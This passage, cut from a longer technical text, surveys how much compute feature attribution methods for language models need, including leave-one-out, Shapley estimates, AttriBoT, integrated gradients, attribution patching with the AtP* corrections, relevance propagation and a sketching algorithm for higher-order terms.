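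Random masks could in principle use the same shortcut, but it would undermine the attribution. Keys and values computed for one passage while another was present may contain information from the other passage. Reusing them after that other passage is removed makes v(S) depend on a feature outside S, which violates one of the conditions for a proper removal. The shortcut is also least reliable when documents depend on each other, and Shapley values are supposed to account for those interactions.

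### AttriBoT

AttriBoT, developed by Liu and colleagues, combines three ways of saving computation to approximate leave-one-out scores for large language models. The value function is the log-probability of the model's original response. In the main experiments, the target model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the prompts contained an average of 38 to 50 sentences or paragraphs to score.

The first is the KV cache, which should make the sweep twice as fast but made it about 1.6 times as fast when measured. The scores should be identical with and without the cache, but rounding errors caused small differences.

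The second is a hierarchy. AttriBoT first removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from a prompt that contains only these paragraphs. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each and we keep two. The first stage runs the model on 90 sentences ten times, and the second runs it on 19 sentences 20 times, for a total of 1,280 sentences. The full sweep processes 9,900, so the hierarchy is 7.7 times as fast.

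This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The correlation would be lower in documents with repeated text, and Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before using the method.

The third is a proxy model. The 70B model writes the response, and a smaller model from the same family computes how the probability of that response changes when a sentence is missing. An 8B model needs about a ninth of the computation, and a 1B model needs a seventieth. On HotpotQA, the correlation with the 70B model's scores was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.88 for the 1B model. Models from other families also worked, but somewhat less well.

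The proxy can also filter the sentences so that the large model scores only those the proxy ranks highest. Liu and colleagues found that the 8B model's top ten sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the 70B model. For 100 sentences, this approach is about eight times as fast as the full sweep and nearly as fast as using the 8B model alone.

Together, these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so attribution could take a thirtieth of the time the model needed to generate the response. Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with the sentences that human annotators marked as important in HotpotQA. With a 300-fold speed-up, mean average precision, which measures how close to the top the marked sentences rank, was only 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out.

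AttriBoT also matched the accuracy of ContextCite, the lasso method from the previous section, with orders of magnitude less compute. But the test defined accuracy as agreement with the 70B model's own leave-one-out scores, while ContextCite estimates a different quantity. The result therefore shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with little compute, but not that its scores are better explanations. AttriBoT has the same difficulty with redundant text as leave-one-out.

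Only the cache gives leave-one-out an advantage over Shapley estimates. A proxy model reduces the compute for every evaluation by the same factor, whatever the mask, and users can also apply Shapley values to paragraphs before sentences. However, the correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 are for prompts with one sentence missing, and a small model might match a large one less well when half of the prompt is missing.

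Liaw and colleagues instead try to reduce the number of calls. They study how many are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with a proven error bound, assuming the model's output is stable. Their algorithm refines another researcher's algorithm for attributing a model's behaviour to its training data.

### Measured run times

Wang and colleagues compared the methods directly on long prompts in their experiments on planted texts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a server with four A100 GPUs. The table gives the average time per response in seconds. The first three datasets are long documents, and the last three are sets of 50 retrieved texts. The third column uses five random orders for the long documents and ten for the retrieved texts.

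| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | Shapley, 20 orders | ContextCite, 500 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 192 | 456 | 1,876 | 411 |
| NarrativeQA | 464 | 1,043 | 4,280 | 648 |
| QMSum | 182 | 418 | 1,703 | 362 |
| NQ | 33 | 152 | 304 | 180 |
| HotpotQA | 27 | 146 | 282 | 170 |
| MS-MARCO | 19 | 108 | 206 | 102 |

Running 20 orders took 9 to 11 times as long as leave-one-out. The ratio would be 20 if every evaluation took the same time, and we would expect about half that if the average mask is half as long as the prompt. Five orders took about 2.3 times as long, close to the predicted 2.5. A KV cache would roughly double these ratios, because it would speed up leave-one-out far more than the random orders.

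Doubling the number of passages in the prompt doubles both the number of evaluations and the length of each input, so the computation grows about fourfold for both methods. NarrativeQA documents are about 1.6 times as long as those in MuSiQue, and leave-one-out took 2.4 times as long on them. At 20 orders, computing Shapley values for a single response took over an hour.

The extra time was worthwhile on these prompts because leave-one-out missed most of the redundant planted texts. It would help little on prompts without redundancy.

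More evaluations are practical when the value function v takes less compute. Chen, Hou and colleagues use 50 random orders for contexts of about ten sentences, which takes 452 evaluations, compared with 11 for leave-one-out. That would take a lot of compute with a large language model, but their v is a network with 3 million parameters. Exact Shapley values for ten sentences take 1,024 evaluations, only a little more than twice as many. With 50 orders, the error bound they prove guarantees only, with 95% confidence, that each score differs from its exact value by at most about half of the full range of v.

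*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model in v with a nearest-neighbour predictor, which predicts a token from the most similar passages in the context. An algorithm can then compute exact Shapley values in time at most quadratic in the number of tokens. The scores describe how the predictor uses the context, which may differ from how the language model uses it.

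Their experiments also show that the benefit of more masks can level off. For 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, they compared the five sentences that ContextCite scored highest with the labelled answers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.329 with 8 masks, 0.405 with 64 and 0.412 with 256. Going from 64 to 256 masks took 192 more evaluations per question and raised the score by 0.007.

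Other timings are harder to interpret. *llmSHAP* (2025) compared exact Shapley values with methods that take less compute, using prompts with 4 to 10 features and two runs for each number of features. One run-time curve fell slightly as features were added, probably because of network delays and differences in response length. Neither is related to the attribution method, so the number of evaluations and the number of tokens processed are better than seconds for comparing methods.

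In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), reading off a Llama model's attention weights took 0.31 seconds per film review. Value Zeroing, which like leave-one-out needs many forward passes, took 45.2 seconds. The paper gives no timings for leave-one-out or Shapley values, but the gap of nearly 150 times shows how much time repeated forward passes can add, even on short texts.

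## What a backward pass adds

Without assumptions about the scores, the methods so far need at least d + 1 evaluations, because each evaluation returns one number. A backward pass returns d numbers, the derivatives of the output with respect to each feature, so one forward and one backward pass can score every feature. These scores approximate the leave-one-out scores, often well for small components inside a model, but the approximation can be very poor where the output is strongly nonlinear in a feature.

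### Why the minimum of d + 1 doesn't apply

A derivative describes a small change, so we first need a way to remove a feature gradually. For a neuron, we can move the activation from its original value towards the replacement value. For text, Liaw and colleagues multiply every attention weight on token i by 1 − w_i and rescale the weights so they still sum to 1. The token is fully present at w_i = 0, and at w_i = 1 the output is the same as if we had deleted the token and left the other tokens at their original positions.

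Let F(w) be the output when the features have removal weights w_1, …, w_d. Then F(0) is v(N), and setting only w_i to 1 gives v(N∖{i}). If v is additive and the output changes in a straight line as each feature fades out, then

F(w) = v(N) − Σ a_i w_i

The derivative with respect to w_i is −a_i, so one backward pass gives every score exactly.

The earlier proof of the minimum used two additive functions that agree on every evaluated mask, although their true scores differ by δ. If both are also linear in the weights, their gradients differ by δ, so a single backward pass distinguishes them. This relies on assuming how the functions behave between 0 and 1. With one feature, F = 1 − w and F = 1 − w² both fall from 1 to 0 when we remove the feature, so both give it a leave-one-out score of 1. But at w = 0 the derivative is −1 for the first function and 0 for the second, so the gradient does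 not show the feature's effect in the second.

The d derivatives take little computation because backpropagation computes the derivatives for the last layers once and reuses them in the earlier layers for every feature.

### The first-order estimate

Let x_i be the original value of feature i, b_i its replacement and f the model's output as a function of these values. The derivative at the original input predicts the output after the replacement:

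f(x with b_i in place of x_i) ≈ f(x) + (b_i − x_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

The leave-one-out score is f(x) minus the left-hand side, so

ℓ_i ≈ (x_i − b_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

If the feature is a vector, such as a token's embedding, we multiply entry by entry and add up the products. If the replacement is zero, the estimate is the gradient times the input.

The next term of the Taylor series gives the size of the error, which is ½(x_i − b_i)² times the second derivative with respect to x_i, taken somewhere between b_i and x_i. The error depends only on curvature in x_i, so interactions with other features don't cause errors on their own. For example, take f = x_1x_2x_3 at the point (2, 3, 4), with zero as the replacement. The estimate for x_1 is 2 × (3 × 4) = 24, and the estimates for x_2 and x_3 are also 24. All three are exact because replacing any factor with zero lowers the product from 24 to 0.

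Because the estimate approximates leave-one-out, it also misses redundancy. Suppose two passages state the same fact and the output is x_1 + x_2 − x_1x_2, with x_1 = x_2 = 1. The derivative with respect to x_1 is 1 − x_2 = 0, and the leave-one-out score is also 0.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses derivatives at many points instead of one. It averages them along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

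score of i = (x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line

Software approximates the average with a fixed number of steps, for example 50. With enough steps, the scores sum to f(x) − f(b), so they have the efficiency property that leave-one-out lacks.

For the product x_1x_2x_3, the derivative with respect to x_1 at a fraction t of the way along the line is 12t², which averages 4. The score of x_1 is 2 × 4 = 8, and the other two features also score 8. These are the Shapley values, since the three features share an interaction of 24 equally.

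The match holds whenever f is linear in each feature separately. Then (x_i − b_i) times the derivative at fraction t equals the expected marginal contribution of i when each other feature is present with probability t. The Shapley value is the average of this quantity over t, so 50 steps approximate the Shapley values of such a function however many features it has.

Neural networks are not linear in each feature, so integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. Suppose f is the larger of x_1 and x_2, the input is (2, 1) and the baseline is zero. Since x_1 is larger all along the line from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients gives scores of 2 and 0, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

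### Costs in forward-pass equivalents

The table counts a backward pass as two forward passes. Attribution patching applies the first-order estimate to components inside a model. It takes the replacement values from a second prompt, which adds a forward pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate, fixed baseline | 1 | 1 | 3 |
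| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 0 | d + 1 |

For the prompt with 98 sentences, leave-one-out takes 99 forward passes, so integrated gradients saves no compute. With 350,208 neurons, leave-one-out takes more than 2,000 times as much compute as integrated gradients and almost 90,000 times as much as attribution patching. However, backward passes need more memory because they use values that every layer computed in the forward pass.

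Sometimes the quantity to be explained requires a backward pass, as when a developer wants to know which parts of a training example are responsible for the size of its gradient. Each evaluation of v then takes a forward and a backward pass, equivalent to three forward passes. This triples the compute for both leave-one-out and Shapley estimates, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Gradient methods still work, because software can differentiate a backward pass too, though this multiplies their compute by another constant factor.

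A backward pass saves a different amount of compute for connections between features. Two layers with d features each have d² pairs, and measuring how much each connection matters to the output by ablation takes about d² forward passes. A single backward pass from one feature in the later layer gives its derivatives with respect to all d features in the earlier one, so integrated gradients needs about d forward and d backward passes per step. With 1,000 features per layer and 50 steps, that is 50,000 passes in each direction, or about 150,000 forward-pass equivalents, compared with a million for ablation. Ablation takes less compute below about 150 features per layer, and for a single pair it takes one pass instead of 50 steps.

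### Attribution patching on Pythia models

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching (AtP) for language models in 2022, though researchers had already used similar formulas to prune neural networks. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically compare AtP with other fast ways of finding important components.

The exact method being approximated is activation patching. In one example, the model reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and should continue with "Spain". Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its activation on a prompt about Beijing and China, then measures the change in the log-probability of "Spain". This is leave-one-out with a filler from another input, and the size of the change is the component's importance.

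Each neuron counts as a separate feature at each token position, so the number of features grows with the length of the prompt. For Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion features. Exact patching would take 2.7 billion forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of four.

The experiments used smaller models, from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues compared the following ways of deciding which features to check first.

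| Method | How it finds candidates |
|---|---|
| One at a time | Patches single features in random order |
| Subsampling | Patches a random 1% or 3% of the features together, many times, and compares the average effect with and without each feature |
| Blocks | Patches fixed groups of 2 to 250 features, then checks the members of the strongest groups first |
| Hierarchical | Does the same with groups inside groups, splitting each into three |
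| Attribution patching | Ranks all features by the first-order estimate |

Subsampling is the difference-in-means estimator. Each run leaves 97% or 99% of the features unpatched, so it estimates a quantity close to the leave-one-out score. If features interact only in pairs, its bias relative to that score is the share of patched features times the sum of feature i's interactions with the other features.

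If only one of n features has any effect, a search that splits groups into B parts takes about B × log_B(n) passes to find it. This number is smallest when B is 3, which is why the search splits groups into three. For 2.7 billion features, it would take about 60 passes. This is an ideal case, because in practice many features have some effect.

After ranking the features, each method patches them one at a time from the top of its list, a step the researchers call verification. They counted the forward passes, including those for the initial estimates, needed to verify the K features with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking would take K passes. Ranking an unimportant feature too high adds one extra pass, but an important feature far down the list may never get checked.

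Attribution patching needed significantly fewer passes than all the alternatives, most of which needed fewer than checking features one at a time. This held for neurons and for attention components (the queries, keys, values and outputs of each head), and across model sizes. It also held on average over many prompt pairs, including 120 about who gave a drink to whom and 100 about choosing between "a" and "an". The Barcelona prompt pair may be an easy case because the prompts differ in only one fact, but attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments.

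Kramár and colleagues compared rankings and did not report how closely the estimated effects match the true ones, so someone who needs the size of an effect should still patch the feature. They also tested only small components. Patching a larger component, such as a whole layer, changes the computation more, so its effect is probably less linear. They suggest ordinary patching for whole layers.

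### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The same study found two situations in which attribution patching overlooks important features, and proposed a correction for each. The corrected method is called AtP\*.

The first problem arises in attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token, and softmax converts these scores into weights that sum to 1. When one token has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes that weight. If only one key changes, the weight on that token is an S-shaped function of its score. Suppose patching lowers the token's score, relative to the others, from 8 to −2. Its weight falls from almost 1 to 0.12, but the derivative at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.003.

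The correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. This removes the linear approximation from the step that caused the error but keeps it for the rest of the model. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. A naive version for keys would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but the version used takes time proportional to the square, as ordinary attention does.

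The second problem occurs when a component affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through a later layer, is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. That is a tenth of the true value, so the component falls far down the ranking.

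GradDrop, the second correction, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. In a model with 12 layers, the example works out as follows:

- Dropping the component's own layer gives 0.
- Dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00.
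- Dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01, as before.

The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the component is now much harder to overlook. For a 12-layer model, GradDrop adds 12 backward passes, equivalent to about 24 forward passes. Attribution patching and the attention correction bring the total to just under 30. Reusing intermediate results can reduce the extra backward passes to about half the number of layers.

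The attention correction accounted for most of the improvement in attention components on the Barcelona prompt. GradDrop raised the rank of a few important neurons that the uncorrected estimate had placed very low. It helped less on averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the attention correction alone for attention components and the plain estimate for neurons.

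The ranking can still miss features with large effects after both corrections, so the paper also proposes a statistical check. After setting aside the top candidates, a user patches random subsets of the remaining features and tests the hypothesis that at least one of them has an effect of at least θ. The smallest θ that the test can reject is an upper bound, at the chosen confidence level, on the effect of any feature the ranking missed. More samples tighten the bound. The test assumes that the effects of patched features roughly add up, so strong interactions could make it unreliable.

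For reasons that remain unexplained, AtP\* did notably worse on the prompts about giving a drink when the researchers reversed the procedure and inserted activations from the original prompt into a run on the reference prompt.

First-order estimates also extend to connections between components. Each estimate is the product of two vectors, one depending only on the earlier component and the other only on the later one. The model passes needed for attribution patching already provide nearly everything required to compute both vectors. Each pair of components then needs one vector product, so the number of passes stays constant, but the arithmetic grows with the square of the number of components.

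### Relevance propagation compared with leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward through the model, but it uses rules for dividing the output instead of derivatives. It starts with the output value and splits it at each operation among that operation's inputs, keeping the total the same down to the features. It takes one forward and one backward pass, so it could substitute for leave-one-out with less compute.

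*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that LRP scores can depend on how the calculation is written. AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP, splits relevance equally between two numbers that the model multiplies. At (2, 3, 4), this rule gives different scores for (x_1x_2)x_3 and x_1(x_2x_3), although both are the same function. The table compares AttnLRP with the other methods on this example, all with zero as the baseline.

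| Method | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| First-order estimate | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Relevance, (x_1x_2)x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance, x_1(x_2x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The same thing happened in a small attention model without softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. When only the order of the matrix multiplications changed, the correlation between the two sets of AttnLRP scores was 0.79 instead of 1. Neither set correlated much with the leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07).

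A more realistic test used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Masking one token at a time gave exact leave-one-out scores. CP-LRP, an older version of the method, treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance passes through the softmax. Attention rollout uses only attention weights, multiplied across layers. The table gives each method's average correlation with the leave-one-out scores on two datasets, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer reviews). The last two columns come from a deletion test, which compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, and a larger gap between the two is better.

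| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

None of these methods is a good substitute for leave-one-out on long reviews, and even on short sentences the best correlation is only moderate. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute part of the error to a linear approximation of the softmax, and Kramár et al. found the same problem in attribution patching. To address it, AtP\* recomputes the softmax, while CP-LRP skips it.

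However, a low correlation doesn't make a method a worse explanation. Both versions of relevance propagation had a larger deletion gap than leave-one-out, by a factor of two on IMDB. Redundancy between tokens probably explains part of this difference, because the deletion test removes many tokens together, whereas leave-one-out removes one at a time.

The near-zero correlations for integrated gradients should also be read with some caution. Integrated gradients isn't designed to estimate leave-one-out scores. The researchers also rescaled each set of scores to sum to 1, which reverses the sign of every score in a set with a negative sum, and therefore the sign of the correlation. Their comparison covers one small model and omits the plain first-order estimate, so it is weak evidence of how attribution patching would have done.

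### Estimating the higher-order terms from random directions

Liaw and colleagues keep the first-order estimate and add an approximation of what it leaves out. With F(w) as above, the output after removing feature i is

v(N∖{i}) = F(0) + (first derivative for i) + (second-order term for i) + (third-order term for i) + …

One forward and one backward pass give the first two terms exactly for every feature. The second-order terms are harder to obtain. They are half the diagonal entries of H, the d × d matrix of second derivatives.

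Random directions let us estimate the diagonal of H without computing the whole matrix. Software can calculate how the gradient changes as w moves in a direction g, which gives the product Hg using the compute of a few model runs. Entry i of Hg mixes H_ii with the other entries in its row. Multiplying entry i by g_i and averaging over random directions cancels the contributions from those other entries. For example, let H have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 4).

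| Direction g | Hg | Each entry times its g_i |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −3) | (1, 3) |
| Average | | (2, 4) |

The average is the diagonal. The actual algorithm draws the entries of g as random complex numbers so that the same method also works for third- and higher-order terms. One run along g, called a sketch, estimates all the terms up to a chosen order for all d features.

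For the method to work, the higher-order terms must be small enough to ignore beyond some point, and their estimates must not be too noisy. Both follow from an assumption called stability. Let T_r be the full table of coefficients of order r in the Taylor series, including those that involve several features, and let its size be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Stability requires that for every number B,

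size of T_r ≤ α(B) / B^r

where α(B) does not depend on r. With B = 4, for instance, the bound on the coefficients shrinks at least fourfold with each order. To be useful for long prompts, α must also stay bounded as the number of features grows. This makes stability a limit on the total amount of curvature, so when there are very many features, most of them must have small higher-order terms.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

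```
compute F(0) and its gradient
repeat m times:
    draw a random direction g
    differentiate the gradient along g, up to order N
    for each feature, record an estimate of each higher-order term
for each feature:
    drop the most extreme estimates and average the rest
    estimate how noisy its estimates are
remove the K features with the noisiest estimates one at a time,
    and use their exact scores
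for all other features, add the averages to the first-order estimate
```

Suppose we want an error of about ε. Because stability limits the total squared noise over all features, only about 1/ε of them can have a squared noise above ε. The algorithm evaluates these exactly. Each remaining feature has a typical noise of at most √ε per sketch, and averaging 1/ε sketches reduces it to ε. The total is therefore about 1/ε sketches and 1/ε exact evaluations. A more careful analysis adds a factor of √log(1/ε), so for a fixed probability of success the number of calls is of order

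√log(1/ε) / ε

This doesn't depend on d. If it exceeds d, the algorithm simply computes every leave-one-out score.

A direct adaptation of Sam Gunn's earlier algorithm for training data would differentiate the output along g, rather than differentiating the gradient along g. Each feature's noise could then depend on all the coefficients, rather than only on those that involve the feature. It would need on the order of log(d)/ε² sketches, ignoring smaller factors. Differentiating the gradient takes only a constant factor more compute per sketch and replaces 1/ε² with roughly 1/ε.

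The constants in the proof are large. For an error of ε = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas give about 110,000 sketches and 3,000 exact evaluations. By that count, the guarantee improves on leave-one-out only for prompts with well over 100,000 features. A sketch also takes more computation than a forward pass because it includes a backward pass and carries several orders of derivatives. Proofs like this usually overstate the number needed in practice, but the theorem doesn't give that practical number.

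### The lower bound on the number of calls

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. They consider outputs of the form F(w) = wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix. Removing only feature i gives the output A_ii, so finding the scores means finding the diagonal of A. The gradient at w is 2Aw, and its derivative along g is 2Ag. Each call therefore gives only two products of A with a vector, even though it returns many numbers.

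Now let A be random. After at most d/8 such products, at least half of the diagonal entries still contain an independent random part that can't be determined from the answers, so the largest error is likely to be of order √log(d)/d. An error below ε therefore requires a number of calls of order √log(1/ε)/ε, or of order d if that is smaller, which matches the algorithm.

This argument takes the gradient at the full input as given, so the difficulty comes entirely from curvature. For an additive function with a straight-line F, no further calls would be needed. The bound also assumes that an algorithm can use only the model's outputs and derivatives. An algorithm that examines the model's internal operations might need less computation, as the attention correction in AtP\* does for one source of curvature.

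### A test with twelve paragraphs

The experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used a prompt of 12 short paragraphs and a question about the colour of a ceramic coating. Only paragraph 7 contained the answer, blue. The output to explain was the log-probability of a fixed answer sentence, and the features were whole paragraphs.

The researchers first ranked the paragraphs by the size of their derivatives and evaluated the top one, paragraph 7, exactly. They then estimated the scores of the other 11 with eight sketches, and repeated this 128 times with new random directions. For each term up to the fourth order, they dropped the highest and lowest of the eight estimates and averaged the other six.

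The estimated size of the coefficients fell with each order, as stability requires. For the same number of sketches, differentiating the gradient gave less variable estimates than differentiating only the output. For the paragraphs shown, the algorithm's estimate of its noise stayed above the actual noise, so it would have been a safe guide to which scores needed exact evaluation.

Four orders on one prompt can't establish stability, which is a condition on every order and on how the coefficients behave as prompts get longer. The decline was also measured with paragraph 7 held in place, so it doesn't show the curvature of the paragraph that mattered most. With 12 features, sketching saved no computation, since eight sketches take at least 24 forward-pass equivalents and leave-one-out takes 13 forward passes. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that computing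 all 12 scores directly may be faster.
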